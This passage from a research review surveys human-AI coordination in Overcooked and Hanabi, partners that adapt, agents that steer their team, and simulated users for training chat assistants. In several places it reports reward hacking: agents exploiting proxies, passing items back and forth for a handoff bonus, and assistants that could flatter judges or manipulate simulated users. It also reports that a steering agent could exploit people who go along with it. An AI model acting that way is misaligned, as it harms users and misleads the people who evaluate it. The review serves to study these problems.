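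Zhang and colleagues then looked at what the learner's memory contained. A simple classifier could predict from $z_t$ whether the current partner was an early, middle or late version, and it grew more accurate as the game went on. The same test failed on agents that had trained in varied kitchens without varied partners. The result was weaker with people, though those the classifier labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average.

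The learner also acted on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while the upper pot has two and the nearer pot has one. With a skilled partner, it usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, where the partner is likely to add the third. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. Across all five standard kitchens, its choices in the same situation depended on the partner's stage of training more than chance would explain. But the memory seems to record general skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do next.

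### Tests written by hand

The unit tests that Knott and colleagues wrote for Overcooked fall into three groups:

- Some check whether the agent copes with an unusual kitchen. A finished soup stands on a counter, for example, and the agent should deliver it.
- Some check whether it copes with an unhelpful partner, such as one that blocks the onions when there is another onion on a counter.
- Some are meant to require memory, because the agent has to notice that its partner has stopped moving or is acting at random.

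Each situation comes in several versions, because a trained network may pass with a plate on one counter and fail with it on the next. To check that the tests were fair, Knott and colleagues ran them on a planner they had programmed by hand. It passed 86 per cent of the first group and 95 per cent of the second, well above the trained agents. It also passed 75 per cent of the third group with almost no memory, so passing those tests is weak evidence that an agent has recognised what kind of partner it has.

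Starting training games from situations in recorded human games had improved these test results without raising the average reward. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, starting from saved situations did raise the average, but those situations came from the test partners' own games. The two results are compatible because practice in unusual situations raises the average only if the test partners often create similar situations.

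Knott and colleagues dropped any situation in which the right response was unclear, for instance when either an onion or a dish would be sensible depending on the partner's plans. This keeps the scoring simple but removes most of the situations in which a convention matters. A perfect score would show that an agent knows the game and can handle a difficult partner, but it would be little evidence of whether two competent cooks with different habits could work together.

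### Standing in for people

A human proxy is a trained network with its own weaknesses. Liang and colleagues chose not to use their proxy to judge agents that had trained with a clone of human players. They argued that such agents can easily exploit the proxy to get scores that do not carry over to people.

A proxy can also mislead when no method has trained with anything like it. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent in 6,000 small kitchens with frozen earlier versions of itself, concentrating on the combinations of kitchen and partner that gave the lowest scores. The agent beat three competing methods in all five test kitchens when paired with a proxy, but in only four when paired with 20 students. The exception was the hardest kitchen, where the cooks had to work around each other without colliding and the partner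 mattered most. Twenty people are too few to settle whether the proxy was misleading there.

The most careful use of proxies so far is the Hanabi challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues set up in 2025. They keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train with them. Each team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The results include both the median and the average score. Other-play averaged only 13.91 with the two-player proxies because of frequent disastrous games, but its median was 19, close to the median of 20 for a best response to a clone.

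An optional second part asks agents to predict the next move in human games they have not seen. Among agents limited to the public recordings, the clone predicted best, with an error of 0.86, although it played terribly with the proxies. The best response to a clone played far better but had an error of 10.82. Predicting what a person would do in one's place is evidently a different skill from playing well with them.

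Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 in two-player games, and 9.91 when the prompt explained the conventions that the recorded players used. In three-player games, it averaged 14.62 with the explanation, more than any agent that had trained on the public recordings. Each score is an average over 100 games, and language models have improved a lot since then.

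To check that the proxies play like people, Dizdarević and colleagues compared them with recorded games. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63 per cent of the time, and the three-player proxies' about 44 per cent. When the proxies played a card, they also had about as much information about it as people did. But the recorded players were very good at using their shared conventions. In the public sample, two-player teams averaged 23.4 points out of 25 and never scored below 13. Such games contain little evidence of how people respond to baffling moves, which a new agent is likely to make. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real validation would be to have people play with the proxies.

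Trials with people also need care. In their 2022 Hanabi study, Hu and colleagues gave every player a random username and made the agents wait before moving, longer when the choice was close, so that nobody could recognise them by their speed. They also warn against reading too much into the agents' lead over human experts, because advanced players rarely play the standard two-player game and many play mostly with people they know.

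## What changes when the partner is a person who adapts?

A person learns an agent's habits and changes how she plays. An agent cannot learn to use this adaptation from a partner that never adapts, as Carroll and colleagues noted of their clone. Human adaptation can also make a rigid agent look good. Suppose a person who usually keeps right meets a robot that always keeps left in a corridor ten times. They block each other the first time, then she changes sides and they pass the other nine times. A robot that changes sides to suit her would also pass nine times, as long as she stays on the right. The scores are equal, although in the first case she did all the adjusting. If both change sides after every collision, they never pass. With people who adjust quickly, a test that counts only successes would therefore rank the rigid robot above the accommodating one. To find out who adjusted, researchers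 would have to compare each player's habits early and late in the session.

### Leading a partner who follows

The simplest adaptive partner always makes the best reply to the learner's last move. In *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) worked out how a learner should play with such a partner when both want the same thing.

Suppose two players each choose one of two tools every round. They earn 10 if both choose the tool they use now, 20 if both choose a better one, and 0 if their choices differ. If the learner switches to the better tool, they earn 0 in the first round, but the partner then switches too and they earn 20 in every later round. Over $n$ rounds, switching earns $20(n-1)$ and staying earns $10n$, so the totals are equal after two rounds and switching earns more over any longer period. A learner trained with a partner who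 never gives up the old tool would learn to keep using it, because switching would earn 0 in every round.

The learner gives up more by leading when the partner has a longer memory. If the partner responds to the learner's average behaviour over its last ten moves, it switches to the better tool once the share $q$ of those moves made with that tool satisfies $20q > 10(1-q)$, or $q > 1/3$. The learner must therefore score zero for four rounds, and leading beats staying with the old tool only over more than eight rounds. If the partner averages over the whole history, then after 100 rounds with the old tool the learner must score zero for 51 rounds before the partner switches.

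With more than two actions, the learner also has to choose a sequence of actions. In this example from Stone and colleagues, the players start on their first actions and earn 25.

| | Partner's action 1 | Partner's action 2 | Partner's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's action 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner's action 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Learner's action 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

If the learner switches directly to its third action, the pair earns 0 once and 40 from then on. If it goes through the second action, they earn 10, then 33, then 40. Compared with earning 40 throughout, the pair loses 40 points by switching directly and 37 by going through the second action. With a partner that remembers three moves, switching directly becomes slightly better, because the pair loses 80 points instead of 81.

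If the partner remembers one move, the best route never needs more than $\min(x,y)$ steps, counting the starting position, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' numbers of actions. A longer route would have to repeat an action, and the learner could cut out whatever came in between. In 1,000 random games with ten actions each, no best route took more than five steps. If the partner remembers $k$ moves, the route can take $(\min(x,y)-1)k+1$ steps, and Stone and colleagues conjectured that it never takes more. Longer memory also makes the route much harder to find. In 30 seconds, their program could handle 60 actions per player when the partner remembered one move, but only four actions when it remembered five moves.

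A leader may also have to settle for less than the best outcome. In another of their games, the partner acted at random 40 per cent of the time, and the leader did better to aim for a payoff of 99 than 100 because the partner's random moves did less damage there. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, showed that a leader with several followers may be unable to bring them to the best joint action. In that case, the most it can do is lead them into the best cycle of actions within reach.

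These results mostly assume that the leader knows exactly how its partners respond. Mirsky and colleagues describe later work that drops this assumption and trains a network to model how a partner's strategy changes from one interaction to the next. Such a network can learn only the patterns of change that appear in its training data.

### Why no method can handle every adaptive partner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning method can train an agent to cooperate with every person, regardless of how that person adapts.

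In their setting, two players, Alice and Bob, repeat a game like the ones above for ever. Alice knows the payoffs but not how Bob chooses. She succeeds if her long-run average is at least as good as she could have had by sticking to the best single action from the start. Her shortfall is

$$\max_{e}\,V(e,\phi) - V(\pi,\phi),$$

where $\pi$ is Alice's strategy, $\phi$ is Bob's, $e$ runs over her fixed actions and $V$ is her long-run average payoff. The first term includes Bob's reactions, so it gives what Alice would have earned if she had always played $e$ and Bob had adapted to that.

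A Bob who holds grudges makes success impossible. One such Bob matches Alice on her first action until she tries the second, then switches permanently to a safe action that gives a lower reward. Another does the same with Alice's two actions swapped. Alice cannot tell them apart before she moves, and her first move may permanently lower her reward. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore require Bob to be forgiving, which means that whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to an action for good, her long-run average reward must reach a value that depends only on that action.

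Even then, every learning method fails with some forgiving Bob. The proof uses a game with $N$ actions in which a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0, and Bob's strategy depends on how Alice learns:

- If she eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he reliably matches only an action that she was unlikely to settle on. She goes on earning about $1/N$ a round and never finds out that another action would have paid 1.
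- If she never stops experimenting, Bob plays at random each time she takes up an action, for slightly longer than she is likely to stay with it. He would have matched her after that, but she almost always leaves too early.

Some methods might do either. For these, Loftin and Oliehoek prove a shortfall of at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, that is about 0.32 out of a possible 1 a round, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

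The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out an agent that cooperates well with nearly everyone it meets. Bob's strategy is designed to defeat one particular learning method. Loftin and Oliehoek leave his payoffs out of the analysis, but if both players receive the same payoffs, the strategy sacrifices his own reward, which few people would do. The proof also requires the game to go on forever, and for some learning methods it needs a strategy for Bob that no computer program could implement. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether some program can cooperate with every forgiving partner that is itself a program.

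Earlier methods have guarantees, provided that a trial of bounded or slowly growing length is enough to show an action's long-run reward. Some ordinary learners break this condition. One example is a partner that averages over the whole history, a rule game theorists call fictitious play, so the longer the pair has used the old tool, the longer a trial of the new one has to last.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts for a reason. In one version, he uses the simplest strategy that is a best reply to his beliefs about Alice. In another, he can reason only a limited number of levels deep about her reasoning about him. They did not develop learning methods for either. A designer therefore has to assume something about how people adapt. A pool of frozen partners already contains such an assumption, even if no one chose it deliberately.

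### What people want from a partner

People can adapt to an agent only if they can work out what it is doing. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They did not tell the players which agent was which.

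Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Of the eight questions that compared the agents directly, only the one about mental workload showed no clear difference. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

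Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the other-play agent, and all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 more experienced players rated the other-play agent lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner's moves follow no pattern they know.

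The study also gives some indirect evidence about who adjusted. Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first (p = .009). Neither agent learned between games, so the improvement must have come from the people. But they played the second set with a different agent, so they had probably just become better at the game. Scores also rose within a set, where people could get used to one agent's habits, but that rise narrowly missed significance (p = .061).

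The study tested only one agent of each kind, so it could not show that people prefer hand-written rules in general. A larger trial, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), suggests they do not. Each of its 241 participants played with two of eight agents. They gave agents trained with off-belief learning some of the highest ratings for teamwork. They rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly, perhaps because fewer of them were Hanabi experts than in the earlier study.

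A team's score was again only weakly related to how people rated the agent, with a correlation of 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded. An agent's average score with unrelated AI partners did not significantly predict its rating. People could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses after the agent played a card followed a card it should have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues recommend that training penalise moves that look like blunders, even when they are part of a good plan. They also compared how well various measures of an agent's play predicted its rating, but that ranking is fragile because it is based on only eight agents.

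Hanabi players share the same goal, so a partner can disappoint them only by playing badly or confusingly. In a mixed-motive game, people also have to judge the partner's goals. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied this with 501 people and a game called Coins. Two players collect coins in their own and each other's colours. Any coin earns the collector 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points.

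Researchers trained a selfish agent and a considerate one that also valued the other player's reward, and made a clumsy version of each by overriding about half its moves. In the first of three studies, people rated the considerate agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the original agents as more competent than the clumsy versions. They preferred both considerate agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, which makes sense because it was worse at taking their coins.

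Ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's preferences better than the score did. In the third study, people played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Their impressions again predicted this choice better than their score did. This matters for judging accommodation because someone who has to keep working around an agent may score well and still not want it as a partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from 409 people to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. One of its agents learned Hanabi by playing with a rule-based program.

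### Agents that steer the team

Most of the agents described so far try to fit in with whatever their partner does. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, instead train an agent to move the team towards a better way of working. Their method, influence-based team steering, has four steps:

1. Train a varied pool of teams in self-play. Besides the usual reward, an agent earns a bonus when its action makes it more likely that a teammate will soon do something that changes the state of the kitchen, such as picking up an onion.
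2. Train a network to watch recent play and estimate how closely it resembles each team in the pool.
3. Freeze the pool and train a new agent with partners from it. The agent earns a bonus whenever the play comes to resemble the higher-scoring teams more closely.
4. Repeat the third step for each position in the team, then train a single agent to imitate all the results.

The bonus in the third step depends on a running estimate of quality,

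$$Q(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m),$$

where $p_t(m)$ is the estimated resemblance to team $m$ after the history $h_t$, and $S(m)$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the pool has two teams, with scores of 1 and 0.4. If play resembles both equally, $Q$ is 0.7. If the resemblance to the better team rises to 0.8, $Q$ rises to 0.88 and the agent earns a bonus in proportion to the 0.18 difference. It loses nothing when $Q$ falls.

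Sheng and Paleja also tried rewarding agents for handing items to each other. In a three-cook kitchen where ingredients have to pass along a line, teams trained this way scored 48.0, compared with 155.5 for teams trained with the influence bonus. Some of the teams rewarded for handoffs had learned to pass items back and forth to collect the reward.

In a test of the steering agent with 30 people, ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. The steering agent scored significantly higher than its two competitors, GAMMA and a pool that rewards varied actions, in one of the three kitchens each group played in. With one person, this was the kitchen with the line of cooks, where it scored 251.4 against 217.0 for the better competitor. With two people, it was Forced Coordination, where it scored 479.1 against 435.1.

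The trial compared whole methods, so the gains may have come from better training teams rather than from steering. The questionnaire nearly asked who adapted to whom, since one question was whether people often had to adjust their actions to account for the AI teammate. However, the published ratings are averages for fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance rather than results for individual questions. People who played in pairs trusted their human teammate more than the agents. Players could not speak, and the game waited until everyone had moved, so the results may not apply where people can object or have to hurry.

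The steering agent also learned only with frozen partners, whereas a person may notice the steering and resist it, or follow for a while and then lose patience. Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could disrupt coordination between the people on a team or pursue reward at the expense of what those people want. They call for safeguards to protect users' autonomy.

### Who should give way

The two corridor walkers who keep changing sides need a way to decide who should adjust. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, looked for the rules people use in a similar situation. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle as they approach a crossing. Each player can change only their own speed. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. The first to cross gains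 50 points, while a collision leaves the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

From 3,456 encounters between 96 people, Yang and colleagues identified three features of successful crossings:

- The outcome became predictable early.
- The players took complementary roles, with one pressing ahead and the other yielding.
- The order of crossing reflected who had the advantage. Players with a head start or a higher speed tended to go first, and from equal positions the vehicle went first more often.

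Yang and colleagues call the second feature "value alignment", but they calculate it from speeds and distances, so it measures who pressed ahead rather than what either player valued.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for five language models and first tested the models with recorded human movements. Because a recording cannot react to the model, they stopped each test after two seconds. The language models were too slow for live play, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four different sets of instructions.

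Twenty-four people then played 72 rounds each with these networks. With the three principles, the two players' combined score averaged nearly four times what it was with a plain description of the task, and 43 per cent more than when two people played together. The plain description was a weak comparison, though, and an instruction to put avoiding collisions first came within about 12 per cent of the best result. People's own scores were also highest with the three principles, averaging 68 points.

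The principle about advantage mattered most when an agent played with a copy of itself. Without it, two identical agents had no good way to take different roles and scored lower. Networks that imitated human players also did worse than the network with the principles. The network trained only on the best human crossings did worse than those trained on a wider range of crossings, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

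A crossing took about six seconds, and people did not know who their partner was. In the recorded games between people, Yang and colleagues rotated the partners to limit learning between rounds. The study is therefore good evidence about how partners adjust to each other within a single encounter, but it offers little evidence about a person who works with the same agent for weeks.

### Accommodating or steering

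Reward gives an agent a strong incentive to steer. In the game with two tools, suppose the partner will follow with probability $p$ and otherwise never leaves the old tool. The agent switches, waits one more round to see whether the partner follows, and goes back if not. Over $n$ rounds, its expected total is

$$p\cdot 20(n-1) + (1-p)\cdot 10(n-2) = 10n + 10pn - 20.$$

This is more than the $10n$ from staying whenever $pn$ is greater than 2. Over 50 rounds, the attempt is worth making even if only one person in twenty would follow. The calculation doesn't include any annoyance the attempt causes the other 19.

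It also assumes that the better tool is better for both players. Suppose the person would get 10 a round from the old tool and only 8 from the new one, perhaps because the new one hurts her wrist, while the designer's reward still counts the new tool as 20. If the agent insists on the new tool, she will follow, because 8 is better than the 0 she gets from a mismatch. The score goes up and the two appear to cooperate smoothly, but she is worse off than with the old tool. An agent that learns to rely on her going along just to avoid a mismatch is close to exploiting her, even if its designer meant only to raise the team's score.

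Accommodation has drawbacks too. An agent that always adopts the person's current habit will leave her with the old tool even when the new one would suit them both, and two partners who both give way can block each other indefinitely. The case for steering is good when the agent has strong evidence that the person shares the goal, she can see what it is trying to do, and it goes back to her habit if she does not follow. The case is weaker when the reward is only a rough guess at what she wants.

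The choice that McKee and colleagues gave their participants would help tell these situations apart. If the person can earn 9 a round by working alone, she will leave an agent that insists on the new tool and stay with an agent that accepts the old one. If she had to play every round, the insistent agent would score higher.

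## Do assistants trained with simulated users work better for real ones?

Someone who asks a chat assistant for help with a speech rarely says everything she wants in her first message. She reacts to the draft, remembers a detail, changes her mind or gives up. Training an assistant on such exchanges can take about a hundred thousand conversations, far too many to hold with real people. Developers therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user's side. The simulator stays fixed while the assistant learns, like the clones of human players in Overcooked. Whether the assistant works better for real people depends heavily on how its developers made the simulator.

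### How the training works

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants as follows:

1. Take a real conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's older models. Have a language model summarise what the user wanted. This summary is the hidden goal.
2. Show the goal to the simulator but not to the assistant. The two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or each has written five messages.
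3. Have two judge models read the conversation and the hidden goal, and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
4. Hold five conversations from the same starting point and compare their scores. If these are 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6, so training makes the assistant's replies in the first conversation more likely and those in the last two less likely.

As with a frozen game partner, the user's replies become part of the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that predict what happens next in text, treat a user's reply like the web page that loads after a click. Write $o_t$ for the conversation up to the user's latest message, $a_t$ for the assistant's reply, $x_{t+1}$ for the user's next message, $z$ for the hidden goal and $u$ for the simulator. From the assistant's point of view, the next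 message has probability

$$\Pr(x_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid o_t)\; u(x_{t+1} \mid z, o_t, a_t).$$

The assistant has to infer the user's goal from their messages, just as a learner has to infer which partner from the pool it is paired with. A clarifying question uses a turn but can improve every later reply.

The main difference from a game is the source of the reward. In Overcooked, the rules of the game reward each delivered soup. Here the reward comes from the judgments of two language models, and the simulated user has no reward of its own. An assistant can therefore raise its score by learning what the judges rate highly, such as long answers, or by manipulating the simulated user. The simulator also matters more than a game partner does, because it produces almost everything the assistant encounters in a conversation. In Overcooked, the pots and onions still work as they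 should even if a clone behaves oddly.

### Role-players and a simulator trained on people

Suh and colleagues kept the starting assistant, the judges, the scoring instructions and the learning algorithm the same, and varied only the simulator. They built four simulators from one model with 14 billion parameters:

- The basic role-player follows a prompt that tells it to act as a user, be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. Developers use this kind most often, because it needs no human data.
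- A second role-player starts each conversation with a real user's first message.
- A third also gets a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator had further training on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, where it learned to predict each next message and when people stop. It also starts with a real first message.

The fine-tuned simulator is a behaviour clone that produces text. Like the Overcooked clones, it sometimes got stuck, repeating its last message. When this happened, Suh and colleagues had it try again with more randomness.

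In a test with real users, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
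| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that same partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a moderate improvement. People often described that assistant as more personal and natural, though some found it too long-winded when they wanted something short.

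The trial with people left out the two better role-players. The basic one wrote its own opening messages, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of fine-tuning from the benefit of real openings. The side-by-side format may also have hidden some differences. Because each conversation continued from whichever reply the person preferred, neither assistant could carry out a plan over several turns.

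### Benchmarks and unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators on WildBench, 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat conversations kept out of training. The assistant writes one reply to an existing conversation, and judges not used in training check the reply against about 11 requirements. They also paired the assistants with simulators not used in their training, including one that had learned from later WildChat conversations, in which people talked to newer models. The last two columns give scores out of 100.

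| The assistant's training partner | WildBench requirements met | WildBench wins against the untrained assistant | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the later fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
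| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants scored within about a point of each other with the basic role-player, but were almost ten points apart with the later fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested an assistant only with the role-player it had trained with would miss this difference, just as testing an agent only with its own copy misses its failures in cross-play. The gap between the assistants also widened as conversations with a fine-tuned simulator went on.

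Adding both real openings and personas closed about half the gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator on WildBench. But the benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator and its later version all draw on WildChat, which gives the assistant trained with that simulator some advantage on WildBench. The assistant had less of an advantage in the trial with people, which may be part of the reason its lead was smaller there.

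The lead came mainly from open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 more in editing, than the one trained with the basic role-player. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did not significantly outperform the untrained assistant in numerical accuracy or correct code. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on such tasks depends on solving the problem, which practice with users does little to teach.

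Training with a larger simulator produced a better assistant if the simulator had learned from people. Assistants trained with these fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant in 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent of comparisons, so nearly all the gain from size came between 14 and 32 billion. Assistants trained with role-players with personas won 61.3 per cent when the role-player was the original model, and 60.0 and 63.3 per cent when it was a newer model of 14 or 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues conclude that size does not help role-players, which is slightly too strong, since the assistant trained with the newer 32-billion model narrowly beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion model (53.3 per cent, plus or minus 2.7).

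The assistants were tiny by current standards. The main one had 3 billion parameters, and a second, with 1.5 billion, showed the same pattern on WildBench. A leading assistant already handles conversation far better, so it might gain less from this training. It might also find and exploit a simulator's weaknesses more quickly.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users tend to behave like the helpful assistants they are made from. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* using τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles airline and retail customers. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

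When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's messages. Short messages made up 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's total and 29.0 per cent of people's. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people gave them gradually. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

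One result seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. Four simulators that their developers had fine-tuned to act like users or like people scored 46.9 to 67.2, below most general models. One of them, UserLM-8B, had learned from WildChat too, and it sometimes introduced itself at the start as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak instruction-following, because a simulated customer has to keep to a detailed brief about flights, prices and preferences. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have the same trouble on τ-bench. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning on human conversations helps mainly in the kind of conversation the simulator learned from.

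Zhou and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the rewards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, was no better at measuring users' opinions. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers may be wrong in some of these cases, since they can be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. An assistant trained on either signal would still often learn something that users disagree with.

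### MIMESIS

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator meant to be both realistic and difficult. They first trained general models of 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples. They then trained the simulator to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply.

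The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. In one of these, the simulator played a difficult customer with one of 13 behaviours found in the same conversations, such as judging answers by an unstated standard, adding requirements late or refusing to clarify. It earned more reward for showing the behaviour at a suitable moment and staying natural, and only half the reward if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out. A third of the examples called for an ordinary customer, so that the simulator would not always be difficult.

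Phan and colleagues then froze the 9-billion-parameter version and trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant in five environments, including travel planning and customer service, with rewards from the task. They tested the assistant in these five environments and three new ones, with nine user models that weren't used in its training. An assistant trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.10, and one trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54. The MIMESIS-trained assistant scored higher with all nine user models, by 1.46 to 4.55 points.

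The gain varied by environment. With the four simulated test users built by other teams, the MIMESIS-trained assistant at least tripled the score in an environment called FunctionGym. In the customer service environment, its score was unchanged with two of them, slightly higher with one and lower with the other.

An extra step called coaching raised the average to 31.09. After each conversation, a coach model reads the simulator's private thoughts and next messages, and notes how the assistant's replies could have been better. A copy of the assistant then reads the note and reconsiders each word of the original reply. The word's weight in training is

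$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the word's probability with the note minus the logarithm without it, and $\beta$ is 5. If the note raises a word's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the weight is 0.88. If it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the weight is 0.12. In use, the assistant sees neither notes nor private thoughts.

Phan and colleagues tested the trained assistants with nine language models acting as users, not with people, so the results show transfer from one simulated user to others. They used human data to train the simulator and to check how realistic it was. On a version of Zhou and colleagues' scale without the ratings, MIMESIS scored 80.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 76.7, compared with 91.8 for people. Another purpose-built simulator, Osim-8B, scored 80.4, which suggests that fine-tuned simulators need not perform as poorly as the earlier ones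 did.

Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent completes 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with people and 82 to 84 per cent when leading general models play the customer. But Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6 per cent with the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference comes from the better agent rather than from simulated customers being easier.

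### Simulators that pass as human

One way to make a simulator more realistic is to reward it for fooling a judge. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, the judge sees a person's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one generated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if it is sure which message is real, to 7, if it is sure the generated one is. The simulator's reward is

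$$r = \frac{\min(s,5) - 1}{6}.$$

The limit of 5 is there because, in early experiments, some simulators learned to seem more human to the judge than people did.

In a test, 360 people mistook the generated message for the real one 57 per cent of the time in chats and 50 per cent on the discussion site Reddit. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both. A version that had only learned to imitate people's messages reached 49 and 41 per cent, so imitation alone was already good enough to pass in chats, at least for one message at a time. Whole conversations are harder to fake, and when Phan and colleagues had a language model compare them, it could tell MIMESIS from people about 89 per cent of the time, though such judges are usually better at this than people.

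Passing as human may also be the wrong goal for a training partner. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the real user abruptly changed the subject, while every simulator asked about the assistant's last reply. A sensible follow-up question can look more human than what the person wrote, but an assistant trained only on such questions would get no practice with sudden changes of subject. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with their simulator, so nobody knows yet whether it would be a better training partner than a simulator that only imitates users.

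### What makes a simulated user useful for training

Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with people on nine measures and checked which measures correlated with better assistants. Simulators did better as training partners if their messages were close to real ones in meaning and length, and if they ended conversations when people would. Role-players almost never ended a conversation. Average word length and capitalisation did not correlate with better assistants. The comparison covered so few simulators that it is only a rough guide to what matters.

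It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned simulator helped because it resembled people or because it was more varied. The same question arose about Carroll and colleagues' clone in Overcooked. Suh and colleagues' personas added some artificial variety and did help, but nobody in these studies trained an assistant with a large pool of very different artificial users, the closest equivalent of fictitious co-play. MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in both realism and difficulty, so its results don't settle the question either.

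A simulator may not be necessary, because much of the benefit may come from seeing what people write, and less from practising with a partner that reacts. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies to real WildChat conversations, with the same judges scoring each reply. On WildBench, it beat all the assistants trained with role-players and practically tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3 per cent of their comparisons. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to real conversations. In longer conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the single-reply assistant by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The trial with people did not include the single-reply assistant.

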